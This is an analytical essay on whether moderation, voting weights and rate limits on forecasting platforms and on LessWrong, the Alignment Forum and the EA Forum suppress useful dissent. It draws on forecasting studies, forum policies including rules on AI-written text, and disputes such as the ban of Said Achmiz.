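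Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 written rationales that the project's forecasters gave with their forecasts. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to score each one for 60 patterns of reasoning. Fewer than 1% of the rationales expressed disagreement with teammates, so they dropped that pattern from their analysis. Agreement with teammates was among the patterns that best predicted an accurate forecaster.

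The low figure suggests that teams can improve accuracy without much open conflict, but it does not show that dissent was useless. Some forecasters had no team to disagree with, and the study included only each person's first rationale on a question, when an argument might not yet have started. Agreement may also have been a sign that someone was reading what their teammates wrote.

### Whether readers reward accurate reasoning

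Sorting by votes should help a forum if readers can recognize the reasoning behind accurate beliefs. Karvetski and colleagues were able to test this because each rationale came with a forecast they could score.

In the tournament's last season, the Good Judgment Project had forecasters on a parallel platform rate selected rationales for usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5. These raters had already forecast the same questions, and they saw each rationale without its probability. The project asked them to apply a checklist of good forecasting habits, such as comparing the case with similar past events and considering unlikely outcomes. The analysis covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

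Karvetski and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. The correlation between this relative accuracy and the average rating was 0.07, so ratings accounted for about half a percent of the variation in relative accuracy.

Ratings correlated much more strongly with length (0.62 with the square root of a rationale's word count), although longer rationales in this sample were no more accurate (−0.03). Raters also favored rationales that cited facts, which tended to be more accurate, but they gave this too much weight. They barely penalized signs of extreme confidence, which were the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast after adjusting for the other patterns.

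The figure of 0.07 is low partly because single outcomes are noisy. Someone who correctly judges an event to be 10% likely will still look badly wrong one time in ten. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts. But readers could have done better, since a score that the researchers built from GPT-4o's assessments of the same rationales reached 0.23, after they had tuned it on earlier seasons.

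Readers' ratings were a much better guide to a forecaster's accuracy over many forecasts than to the accuracy of a single forecast, because averaging removes much of the noise. Among 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, the correlation between average rating and average accuracy was 0.40.

Karvetski and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate forecasting study, in which participants rated how much other people's rationales helped them update their own forecasts. The study included 42,809 rated rationales and questions that resolved in 2025.

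| Correlation | Good Judgment Project | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings and accuracy of single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| AI-based score and accuracy of single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Readers' ratings and accuracy of forecasters | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| AI-based score and accuracy of forecasters | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Readers' ratings and square root of word count | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Readers did better on single forecasts in the later study than in the earlier one, and slightly beat the AI-based score. This may be because the later study asked readers what helped them instead of asking them to apply a checklist. But the studies also used different questions and measures of accuracy, so the cause is uncertain. The preference for length appeared in both studies.

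These results suggest that a forum might use ratings to filter out poor posts but should not rely on them to rank good ones. In the Good Judgment data, forecasts with the lowest-rated rationales were clearly worse than those with slightly better ratings. Within each of the middle and top thirds of ratings, higher ratings did not go with more accurate forecasts. In the later study, higher ratings still went with better forecasts at every level, though less strongly.

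A preference for length could work against some dissenters, because a two-sentence comment that points out a fatal mistake may rank below a long defense of the majority's view. But the raters in this study did not know which forecast they were reading about, so it can't show whether they would have marked down reasons for a conclusion they disliked. The raters were experienced forecasters who rated carefully, yet pairs of them agreed only 69% of the time when ratings were divided into high and low. Casual upvotes may be less informative than these ratings, although a popular post can collect many more of them.

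### Forecasters who consult the same AI

Hiding the crowd's forecast can't keep people independent if they all get their opinions from the same outside source. Suppose 100 people forecast a quantity, and each is typically off by 20 points. Their average will typically be off by about 2 points if their errors are independent, but by about 11 if consulting the same AI model gives their errors a correlation of 0.3.

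Switching between models may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters.

This measure exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, two forecasters whose answers were unrelated and varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points would still have errors with a correlation of 0.86. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their answers would still give forecasts about 11 points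 too high.

Spiro also checked whether AI errors had spread to Metaculus users, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community forecasts moved toward the models' later answers, but they also moved toward the truth. After accounting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro found no significant influence from the models (p = .36). The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a modest influence.

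The community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the 568 questions, while the best of the three models scored 0.161. At that time, copying a model would usually have made a Metaculus user less accurate. Those models are now old. With stronger ones, a person could become more accurate by deferring to an AI while the group lost the variety of forecasts that lets errors cancel. Metaculus leaves bots out of its community forecast by default, but it can't easily tell when a person has entered a bot's answer.

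### Removing comments and removing forecasts

None of these studies removed or downranked comments and then measured the effect on forecast accuracy, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The sites do moderate discussion. Metaculus removes spam and comments that are abusive, offensive or intolerant, and notifies their authors by email. It gives people who break these rules a one-week suspension and permanently bans repeat offenders. It also asks members to avoid "excessive editorializing", on the grounds that forecasts and track records need no commentary.

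None of these rules forbids a minority forecast. Under Metaculus's comment guidelines, comments should not merely state the author's opinion unless that opinion is a quantified prediction. A member whose comment is removed can still move the community forecast by entering a probability, but a suspended member can't log in to do so.

Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, lets moderators ban someone from posting without banning them from trading, according to its *Mod Powers*. Someone banned from posting for abuse can therefore still bet against the majority and change the market's price. Other users can still see that someone disagrees, but they no longer see the reasons. On discussion forums, a member who can't post usually has no other way to register a belief.

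Karvetski and colleagues tested whether removing some forecasts would improve a group's answer. They took the first 30 eligible forecasts on each question and kept only 20 or 10. Keeping forecasts from people who had a good record in the previous season, or whose rationales generally showed good reasoning, improved the group's Brier score in several versions of the test. Choosing forecasts by the quality of each rationale made little difference, especially when the researchers used the group's median forecast, which already limits the effect of extreme forecasts.

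This gives some support to judging contributors by their records rather than each contribution alone. But the researchers did not select forecasts by whether they agreed with the majority, and they used old data, so nobody could react to being excluded. On a real site, some of the excluded forecasters might have stopped taking part, and others would have missed their contributions.

Estimize uses disagreement as one sign of a bad forecast. It drops about 2.5% of forecasts from its consensus as unreliable, including those that lie well outside the consensus and that forecasters haven't revised for 60 days. This rule is more defensible than removing all outliers, because an old outlier may be out of date. Da and Huang also left out the flagged forecasts, so we can't tell from their results whether removing them helped.

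### Why hiding the crowd's view differs from hiding dissent

Estimize hides forecasts to make its consensus more accurate. It hides the majority's view along with everyone else's, so newcomers have nothing to conform to. A moderator might give the same reason for hiding dissenting comments. But hiding only dissent has nearly the opposite effect, because newcomers still see the majority's view and have even more reason to conform to it.

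The five users' private estimates of 80, 95, 105, 110 and 115 average 101 when collected blind, and the truth is 100. If the site discarded the 80 for being too far from the others, the average would be 106.25, almost as far off as when everyone could see the earlier forecasts. Removing an outlier can also help if it is extreme enough, but the site has to judge which outliers qualify, a judgment it doesn't need to make when it collects forecasts blind.

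Blind forecasting may also make it easier to disagree. Forecasters who can't see the majority's view don't know whether they disagree with it, so they have no reason to soften their answers to fit in. Forum members who notice that moderators remove dissent, however, have a reason to stay quiet.

Individual Estimize users were less accurate when they couldn't see the crowd's forecasts. A site can reduce this problem by showing people the other forecasts as soon as they have submitted their own. It can then use the first forecasts for the group's consensus and let each person revise for their own benefit. If it instead calculates the consensus from each user's latest forecast, as Da and Huang did, some of the crowd's influence will return.

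This arrangement is simple when each contribution is a number. A discussion forum could ask members for a probability before they open a thread, or hide scores until they have voted, but it could not hide comments from the people who are supposed to reply to them.

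## How LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum moderate

Members of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum mostly argue in prose about questions that have no outcome yet. Moderators and voters therefore can't score members as Metaculus scores its forecasters, and have to judge contributions in other ways. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about reasoning, and it has since become one of the main places to discuss risks from AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a smaller companion site for technical research. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good.

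The evidence below comes from the forums' published rules, their moderators' explanations and their members' replies. It shows what the moderators wanted to achieve, but none of it measures whether the rules made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

### Yudkowsky's argument for strict moderation

LessWrong's moderators trace their approach to Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, in which he argues that good online communities die because they refuse to defend themselves. Someone joins whose comments lower the quality of discussion, and members who dislike censorship hesitate to act. The best contributors then find less worth reading and leave. He says people learn this tolerance in places such as universities, where an institution already keeps most outsiders away. Anyone can join or leave a website, so it has to stay enjoyable to survive. Yudkowsky also thought that people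 who care about rationality tend to doubt themselves too much and would therefore act too late.

On LessWrong, he expected ordinary readers to do much of this work by voting. Some readers want to downvote a comment that seems poor but worry that they merely disagree with it. He bet that the comment really is poor nine times out of ten.

He offered no data for that figure. Even if it is right, readers who follow his advice on 100 such comments will wrongly downvote 10. Those mistakes will probably fall mostly on dissent, because readers hesitated over these comments when they suspected themselves of disliking the conclusion or the author. The essay is mainly about who stays in a community, but downvoting also affects what readers see and what members dare to write.

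### Karma, strong votes and agreement votes

LessWrong's readers can cast a normal vote or, by holding the button down longer, a strong one. Votes from users with more karma also count for more. According to a note in the site's code, one normal upvote from someone with at least 1,000 karma is worth as much as two from new users. In *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, a member who objects to strong votes says they count for at least six times as much as normal votes.

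Weighted voting lets a few people outvote many. If ten readers each give a comment one point and two others each take away six, its score is −2.

Weighting votes by karma gives more influence to people whose contributions the community has already approved, but karma may be a poor guide to their judgment. One LessWrong moderator has written that high karma is almost exclusively evidence of commenting often. Similarly, frequent forecasters on Estimize were more prominent but not more accurate.

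Votes affect what people read by helping determine which posts appear prominently on the front page. They may have less effect on which comments people read. One of LessWrong's developers considers karma almost irrelevant to the visibility of comments, because most threads are short and replies have to stay beneath the comments they answer. A visible negative score may still discourage a comment's author. LessWrong has tried to soften this effect by leaving net losses out of its karma notifications, since its developers think people give too much weight to negative feedback.

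Readers can record agreement or disagreement in a separate vote, which has no direct effect on karma, sorting or rate limits. A comment can therefore score +30 for being worth reading and −10 for agreement, which shows readers that it is unpopular without hiding it. This should give them a less distorted picture of the group's opinions and reduce the penalty for dissent. However, this works only if voters keep the two judgments separate, and members may downvote a comment after seeing that others disagree with it.

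In its guide, the EA Forum asks members not to give a comment a strong upvote merely because they agree with it and want others to see it first. It also forbids voting on the same contribution from several accounts, or voting on many of a person's contributions simply because that person wrote them. LessWrong limits each user to about 100 votes a day so that nobody can dominate the site's ratings by voting on everything.

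### Admitting newcomers

In April 2023, LessWrong's moderators announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that a newcomer's comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Newcomers would also need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote. Many people were joining to discuss AI without knowing the site's standards, and the moderators feared that these newcomers' posts would bury more advanced work. In early 2026, newcomers' comments still needed approval.

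LessWrong's moderators compare the site to a university and a user's first post to an admissions essay. They want the post's main point to be clear within about three sentences. They may reject a contribution because it is hard to read, rude or poorly reasoned, or because it ignores well-known replies to its argument. The site's core readings run to more than half a million words, which would take over 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute, but the moderators recommend starting with a shorter selection.

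Posts about AI face a stricter standard because there are so many of them. One moderator recommended that people whose posts fall short spend about 16 hours reading and about four thinking about a single open question, then write up the result. The moderator was content to lose people whose views seemed confused and who were unwilling to do this work.

This rule affects who belongs to the community as well as what readers see. It also saves members from reading the same objection repeatedly, but the number of newcomers who think of an objection independently can be informative.

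The moderators recognized the danger of turning critics away. One of them wrote that "there's something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and mentioned the risk of groupthink. They say they try not to reject contributions just because they disagree, and they advise critics to address the reasons for a common belief as well as the belief itself. They also planned to publish rejected contributions with the reasons for rejection, so that others could check their decisions. Still, a newcomer who has found a real mistake but doesn't know the standard replies may never be heard.

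The EA Forum is more permissive than LessWrong and tends to downrank weak first posts that LessWrong might refuse to publish. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), moderators review each newcomer's first contribution and let most non-spam contributions onto the front page. They move a minority to the author's personal blog, where fewer people will see them, and ban mainly obvious spammers.

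### How the automatic rate limits work

After people join LessWrong, their karma determines how often they can post. The moderator Raemon designed automatic limits in 2023 and describes them in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. The table shows the comment limits he listed as of 25 January 2025. "Recent karma" is the net karma from a user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the user's own votes.

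| Condition | Minimum number of downvoters | Limit on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | None | 3 a day |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | None | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of 1 or lower, and total karma below 2,000 | None | 3 a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or lower | 3 | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower | 4 | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower, and total karma of 500 or lower | 4 | 1 every 3 days |
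| Karma of −30 or lower on contributions from the past month, and total karma of −1 or lower | 5 | 1 a week |

Similar limits apply to posts. Users with less than 5 karma can publish two posts a week. The harshest limit, for users with recent karma of −60, is one post every four weeks.

A single comment that four people dislike can be enough to limit a LessWrong user to one comment a day. Suppose four people cast downvotes worth five points in total on one of a user's last 20 comments, and nobody votes on the other 19. The user's recent karma is then −5 with four downvoters, so the limit applies. This could easily happen, because most comments on LessWrong get no votes.

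It is less clear which users this limit applies to. Raemon later added that the escalating limits apply only to people with negative total karma, which would exempt most established members. But his list sets no such condition for the limit of one comment a day, and neither does a version of the code that a participant quoted in a LessWrong discussion. In that version, the limit takes effect when recent karma is below −5, so the user in the example would have to lose one more point. It also requires four downvoters, or seven if the user has at least 2,000 total karma, so even a member with thousands of points could face the limit. The developers may have changed the code since then.

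According to a note beside the higher threshold, downvotes on these established users are more likely to come from people who disagree with them than from people who think they are trolls. The developers evidently expect some members to downvote to express disagreement, although the site has a separate vote for that.

### Why the limits exist, and where they fail

The limits save moderators' time. When Raemon designed them, the team was spending about 20 minutes a day reviewing contributions from new or downvoted users, and found it exhausting to decide when to intervene. The limits are also meant to slow down heated arguments. Another moderator prefers them to bans because they don't shut a viewpoint out completely, and because users can see that an automatic rule isn't a pretext for getting rid of dissenters. However, the rule relies on votes, so any bias in the votes also affects who gets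 limited.

The minimum number of downvoters is supposed to stop one angry person or a small clique from restricting someone. Raemon admits that it protects prolific users poorly. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their comments. Suppose three people have downvoted some of a user's last 20 comments, but the user's recent karma is still +6. A fourth person can then trigger the limit by giving two of those comments strong downvotes worth six points each, which lowers recent karma to −6 and brings the number of downvoters to four.

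Raemon suggested asking downvoters whether they wanted the author to comment less overall, and counting only those who said yes. A member replied that people wouldn't answer objectively and wouldn't look through the author's history first.

Raemon wants to restrict mediocre writers without restricting people whose comments are controversial or hard to evaluate. He accepts that the system will sometimes confuse the two, because he thinks mediocre comments do a lot of harm. He thinks most people who complain that LessWrong downvotes them for disagreeing have argued badly or repeated old points. He says voters usually reward good dissent heavily, and mentions a critique that was long the site's most upvoted post.

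However, Raemon writes that low-quality comments usually get some upvotes if they support the consensus and some downvotes if they oppose it. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but if it is accurate, the limits reduce weak dissent more than weak agreement. Suppose two members each write 20 equally weak comments. The one who agrees with the majority averages +1 per comment and ends with recent karma of +20, while the one who disagrees averages −1 and ends with −20. Only the second faces a limit, so over time readers will see more weak arguments for the majority's view than against it.

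Rate limits could affect all three routes from moderation to belief. Readers might mistake a restricted user's slow replies for a lack of answers. The user could combine several replies into one comment, but that makes the thread harder to follow. Some users may leave or avoid controversial subjects. Most of the stricter limits do not apply to comments under a user's own posts, so a dissenter who can still publish a post can usually defend it there.

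Waiting doesn't remove most of the limits, because recent karma depends on the last 20 contributions however old they are. Someone who can comment once a day might need 20 days to replace them all. Members have pointed out that the quickest way to lift a limit may be to write bland comments that nobody votes on, which push the downvoted ones out of the count. Raemon acknowledged the problem but did not plan to fix it unless people began to exploit it. Moderators can also impose limits by hand.

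The EA Forum adopted the same automatic limits in August 2025, mainly in response to new users who posted a lot of poor AI-generated material. One member worried that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence unpopular views. He proposed applying the limits only when about two thirds of all votes were negative, and having a moderator review the case before restricting anyone with a moderate amount of karma. The forum's team agreed to consider this once it had more data.

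In *lw account restricted ok for me but not sure about lesswrong*, a LessWrong moderator described rate limits as an experiment and shared the concern that one comment a day stifles conversation. The moderator was interested in an alternative from the EA Forum, which can automatically collapse a user's comments. Collapsing lets a dissenter answer every critic, but fewer people read the answers.

### Authors who moderate their own critics

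Since February 2018, LessWrong has also let some authors moderate the comments on their own posts. *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* gives the threshold as 100 karma for posts on a personal blog and 2,000 for posts on the front page. These authors can delete comments, with or without a public notice, and ban users from one or all of their posts. They first have to choose a moderation style, ranging from "Easy Going", for authors who delete only obvious spam and trolling, to "Reign of Terror", for authors who delete whatever they find annoying or counterproductive.

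The moderators wanted good authors to feel safe on the site, and hoped that different styles of discussion would compete. They also wanted Yudkowsky to republish his writing there, which he was willing to do only if he could delete comments. The announcement's author acknowledged that this was a big consideration.

This power can leave readers with a filtered sample of comments while they evaluate a claim. After members complained about deletions that left no trace, the team created a public log of moderation actions, including authors' bans, but most people reading a post probably won't check it.

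One member argued that authors are especially likely to be biased when they judge their critics, and promised not to ban anyone. A moderator replied that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which may do more to correct the record than a reply deep in a thread. But people who read only the original post may never find the critic's post, and other critics may keep quiet.

A second moderator shared the worry about suppressing criticism but thought that some commenters are unpleasant enough to drive authors away. An August 2025 statement on moderation, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) released as a recording, also discusses exchanges that demand much more effort from one side than the other. Letting authors ban commenters could therefore make a group's beliefs more accurate by keeping knowledgeable writers who would otherwise stop posting.

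Other tools might keep those writers without hiding criticism. The second moderator suggested letting banned users comment in a separate, collapsed section, or showing response posts above an article's comments. Another member favored a button that hides a critic's comments only from the person who presses it, which GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, already has.

### Civility, politics and pseudonyms on the EA Forum

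The EA Forum's moderators describe their approach as light. They require members to be civil, honest and on topic, and say that substantive disagreement is welcome. They may delete unnecessary rudeness, and they enforce the rules more strictly in heated discussions. Moderators notify authors of removals, and members can appeal.

By default, the forum keeps posts for or against political candidates off its front page, along with posts about policies that have little connection to effective altruism's main causes. Anyone who looks for these posts can still find them. The forum downranks them because of their subject, whichever side they take.

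The forum also lets members use pseudonyms, partly because some people find it easier to express controversial opinions that way. Pseudonyms should weaken the kind of self-censorship that Loury described. The forum forbids members from using several accounts to express the same opinion repeatedly, which could make one dissenter look like several.

### Text written by AI

Both main forums now restrict AI-written text, out of concern for trust as well as quality. LessWrong's earlier policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), asked authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and told them not to use the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the policy amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

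*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced this policy in early 2026. Authors must put text that an AI model wrote or substantially edited into a labeled block. They don't need to label human writing that an AI lightly edited, or facts and arguments that they found with an AI's help and put into their own words. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, even those by established users.

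The moderators mainly argue that readers treat writing as testimony. When an author reports being surprised by a result, readers take this as evidence of what an informed person expected. If a language model wrote that sentence and the author wasn't surprised, the evidence is false, and the author may be unable to defend the claim if asked. Labels on AI-written text could also help readers judge how many independent opinions they are seeing.

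One LessWrong moderator thought the new policy was too lenient and wanted AI text to look like a quotation, so that readers skimming a post would not mistake it for the author's own words. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, had the opposite concern, because he had used AI heavily in several widely read posts and thought labels would have led readers to dismiss them. Moderators replied that his posts were acceptable and that the detector would not have flagged them.

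The EA Forum introduced its own policy on AI writing in May 2026 and revised it on 3 July. At first, authors had to disclose substantial AI writing, but some disclosed trivial uses while others understated how much AI had contributed. Software now estimates the amount of AI text in each post and applies one of three labels, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or no label. It doesn't label comments. Authors can check the label before publishing and dispute it afterwards.

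Tremlett and Francis describe this as a compromise between banning AI text and leaving it to voters. They don't want a ban, because some authors find AI useful for expressing their ideas and some readers don't mind it. But they doubt that voting alone is enough, since an AI-written post can look worth reading but contain hardly any ideas. Moderators therefore also move low-quality posts off the front page, which in practice includes most fully AI-written ones.

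Labels change how readers interpret a post, while rejection changes what they can read and perhaps who contributes. Neither policy tests whether a claim is true. An EA Forum member pointed out that someone can accept an AI's mistaken research, rewrite it in their own words and avoid the label. A careful author who worked through many drafts with an AI may still have their post labelled.

### Curation and the annual review

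LessWrong's moderators also promote, or "curate", posts that they think more people should read. Curation affects beliefs mainly by giving a few posts a much larger audience. Moderators can curate a post without fully agreeing with it, and can say so in a notice. The moderator who curated an essay on AI text and testimony used the notice to add caveats. Curation can bring good dissent to readers' attention even when voters have not upvoted it, but it depends on the judgment of a small team.

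In LessWrong's annual review, members review posts from an earlier year and vote on which were best. More than 2,000 posts from 2018 were eligible for the first review, and the site published a selection of the winners as a set of books. Members voted by a quadratic system, in which each additional vote for the same post uses more points than the one before. In the standard version, the number of points used is the square of the number of votes, so someone with 100 points could cast ten votes for one post or one vote for each of 100 posts. Members can still show that they feel strongly about a post, but unlike an ordinary strong vote, this leaves them with fewer points for other posts.

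The delay gives members time to notice mistakes, see whether an idea proved useful and reconsider posts that had unlucky early votes. This could correct some of the herding in the original scores. But a highly rated post has probably had more readers, so it may also attract more votes in the review. Members who have since left are less likely to take part. The review measures what the remaining members value in hindsight, which may be closer to accuracy than a first reaction but is still opinion.

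### The Alignment Forum's restricted membership

The Alignment Forum, which launched in 2018, controls quality mainly by limiting who can take part. Only approved members, mostly people who do technical research on AI alignment, can post and comment there directly. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong, where any user in good standing can reply. Those replies appear on the Alignment Forum only if a member or moderator promotes them.

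The same post can therefore have a smaller discussion on the Alignment Forum, where readers see mainly what approved researchers think, than on LessWrong, where they also see objections from outsiders. This saves specialists' time and lets them build on shared knowledge, and unlike a ban, it leaves the excluded comments easy to find.

As with Condorcet's juries, whether a small group of specialists is more accurate than a large open forum depends partly on whether the specialists make the same mistakes. If they all learned the field from the same sources, an outsider whose comment appears only on LessWrong might be best placed to notice an error.

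## Disputes over dissent on the alignment forums, and what they show

Members of LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued for years about whether their forums drive out useful disagreement, mostly by citing cases such as a user whom moderators restricted or a critical post that was well received. These cases show how moderators and voters treated particular people, but not whether the community's beliefs became more accurate as a result. A few members have also collected data, mainly on how well calibrated members are and how well karma predicts later opinion.

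### Complaints from restricted users

In 2024, LessWrong's moderators imposed rate limits on more than a dozen users at about the same time. One of them read the others' recent comments to find out what they had in common. Many of them feared that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, so he dropped his initial explanation that the moderators were restricting people who doubted this.

His list is weak evidence against bias, because he didn't know how common each view was on the site. Suppose 80% of all members fear a catastrophe, but only 40% of restricted users do. The list would still include many people who hold the majority view, yet doubters would be six times as likely as other members to be restricted.

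The moderators had found these users partly through votes. Software flagged people who had received about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, on comments that already had negative scores. The moderators reviewed the flagged users and imposed a limit on 60% of them, and one moderator admitted that the rule did not have an impressive record. Their decision not to limit the other 40% is a reason to have a person review such cases, although it doesn't show whether the voters or the moderators judged better.

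Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he sets a higher bar for restricting people who disagree with him, and that he judges how they reason instead of what they conclude. Reasoning and conclusions can be hard to separate, since an argument may look like bad reasoning to someone who doesn't share its assumptions.

Some restricted users complained about the lack of reasons. One asked why a contribution could fall to −15 karma without anyone pointing out a mistake. If the contribution was wrong, neither the author nor other readers could learn why from the downvotes. Another user stopped participating and said rate limits push away anyone even slightly outside a narrow range of views. If other dissenters also leave, moderators will hear fewer complaints, whether or not the problem has improved.

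### Whether voting power reinforces the majority

The dispute on the EA Forum is mainly about giving users with more karma more voting power. A strong vote is worth about two points from a new user and eight or nine from the users with the most karma. Critics fear a feedback loop in which users gain karma by expressing popular opinions, then use their extra voting power to make those opinions more popular.

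One member illustrated the loop with two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. If all votes count equally, the larger faction's comments score about twice as high. If voting power were proportional to karma, each of the larger faction's votes would then count double, and its comments would score four times as high, then eight times, and so on. On the actual forum, voting power rises much more slowly with karma. Since the strongest vote is worth at most about four and a half times the weakest strong vote, the loop soon levels off, but it can still enlarge a majority's advantage.

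One member proposed a way to stop a few strong votes from hiding a comment that most voters like. No more than a third of the votes on each side would count as strong when the forum decides whether to hide something. Suppose nine people give a comment two points each, and three others cast strong downvotes worth nine, eight and seven. Under the proposal, the downvotes would count as nine, two and two, so the comment would score +5 instead of −6 and stay visible.

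A defender of weighted votes argued that they help keep moderation manageable, and reported agreeing with most decisions to vote a post below zero. But people with high karma on a forum probably share many of the other regulars' tastes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the votes were right. Another member replied that people with high karma are mainly those who comment often and in the forum's usual tone.

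Another defense is that the users with the most karma disagree with one another. They include people who work for effective altruism's largest institutions and one of those institutions' harshest critics. If these users vote differently, the extra weight of their votes need not favor a single view. The member who made this point suggested checking whether the highest-scoring posts match the opinions of the highest-karma users, but did not do so.

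The forum has also polled its users on whether voting power should scale with karma. One critic of the system warned that the poll would overstate support for it, because people who had already left in frustration would be missing.

Members can also use votes to punish someone for opinions expressed elsewhere. The same critic said that after he argued against claims about innate racial differences, people also downvoted his older posts, which reduced his voting power. The forum forbids mass downvoting, but administrators do not normally see who cast each vote, so milder retaliation could escape notice. If such retaliation is common, members who express an unpopular opinion on one subject could lose influence on subjects they know well.

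### Critical posts that did well

LessWrong's moderators reply that voters reward good criticism. Their best-known example is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted in 2012. It criticized the institute, a research organization that Yudkowsky had helped found. The institute's director responded that some of Karnofsky's objections were correct, especially those about its past competence, and that the rest were wrong but the institute had not yet answered them clearly in writing. He said it was working on both problems.

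Here a critic apparently helped an organization recognize real faults, which is closer to an improvement in accuracy than a high score. But one member thought the post mostly summarized doubts LessWrong's users already had. If so, its popularity shows that they welcomed criticism of a prominent institution, but not that they rewarded someone for disagreeing with them.

In a second example, from June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and two weeks later the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed. On one ranking of LessWrong's posts by score, Yudkowsky's list was first with 908 points and Christiano's was second with 888. Voters did not bury this challenge to the site's founder. But Christiano was already respected in the field and also considered advanced AI dangerous, so the example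 is little evidence of how voters would treat an unknown critic who rejected that view.

Judging whether voters are biased requires comparing the success rates of criticisms and defenses of the majority view that are similar in quality, including those that few people remember. Chosen examples can't settle the dispute because both sides could find plenty of them whether or not voters were biased. Suppose members write 100 criticisms and 100 defenses, all equally sound. If 60 of the defenses but only 20 of the criticisms score well, voters are heavily biased, yet a moderator can still name 20 successful criticisms. A complainant could name 40 good criticisms that failed even if voters treated the two sides equally and 60 of each scored well.

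Yudkowsky's main evidence for strict moderation has the same weakness. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, he says he has seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little. He does not say how many communities died despite trusting their moderators, or how many survived despite distrusting them.

A fair comparison has to hold quality constant. Gwern's experiment with planted praise and criticism tried to do this, but it was so small that dropping one very popular post raised the p-value for the effect on posts' scores from .11 to .20. A test of dissent would also need matched arguments for and against a belief that most members hold.

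### The case for banning a persistent critic

In August 2025, Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. Achmiz had commented there since 2010, often asking authors to define a term, give an example or justify a claim. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka explains the decision and admits it has a downside. He fears that a forum can become a place where people exchange vague praise and protect one another's reputations, or one where they tear down each other's work without improving it. He believed Achmiz's criticism protected LessWrong from the first kind of decline but pushed it toward the second.

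Habryka's argument starts from a guess that a satisfactory answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. At that ratio, a critic who writes for an hour a day can create five hours of work for authors. Critics can also stop whenever they like, while authors feel obliged to keep replying because readers may take an author's silence to mean the author has no answer. The person with the most spare time may therefore win an argument without having the better case.

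Habryka also argues that votes mislead authors about what LessWrong users think. An opening criticism usually gets upvotes from a broad group of readers, but fewer people vote on each further reply. By about the third level, he believes, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users. If those voters favor the critic, the author sees downvotes on every answer and may conclude that most LessWrong users disagree.

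Habryka says he is not confident about this because he does not look at data on who votes. Lightcone could check by counting how many people vote at each level of a thread, which would not require identifying anyone. If he is right, the problem presumably affects other long threads too, so it may be a better reason to change the voting system than to ban one person. Habryka himself says it would not be enough to justify a ban.

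The third premise is that exhausted authors leave. If they would have written sound and original posts, readers lose knowledge that criticism cannot replace. Other authors may see this happen and avoid the site, which would make the loss larger and harder to measure.

Habryka adds an argument from the economics of crime. If people are unlikely to get caught, the penalty has to be larger to deter them. If an offense brings a benefit of 10 and has a one in five chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 50. He applies this to hostility disguised as innocent questions, which he considers harder to prove than open insults. But moderators are also more likely to accuse innocent people when an offense is hard to recognize. A heavier penalty makes those mistakes more harmful and may frighten people who only want clarification.

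The ban followed years of milder measures, including warnings and a three-month limit of three comments per post per week. Habryka considered asking an independent panel to decide, but thought good judges would be hard to recruit and would have little stake in the result. He preferred to take personal responsibility. He also promised to encourage colleagues to publish their disagreements with his decisions, and he let Achmiz defend himself under the announcement for two weeks. These steps let readers hear objections to the decision, but Habryka still decided whether the objections were convincing.

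### Davis's reply

Zack M. Davis, another long-standing member, replied in May 2026 with *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. He argues that a moderator should first ask whether a criticism is correct and relevant. In his view, Habryka describes how the comments made authors feel and how much work they caused, but hardly considers whether Achmiz was right.

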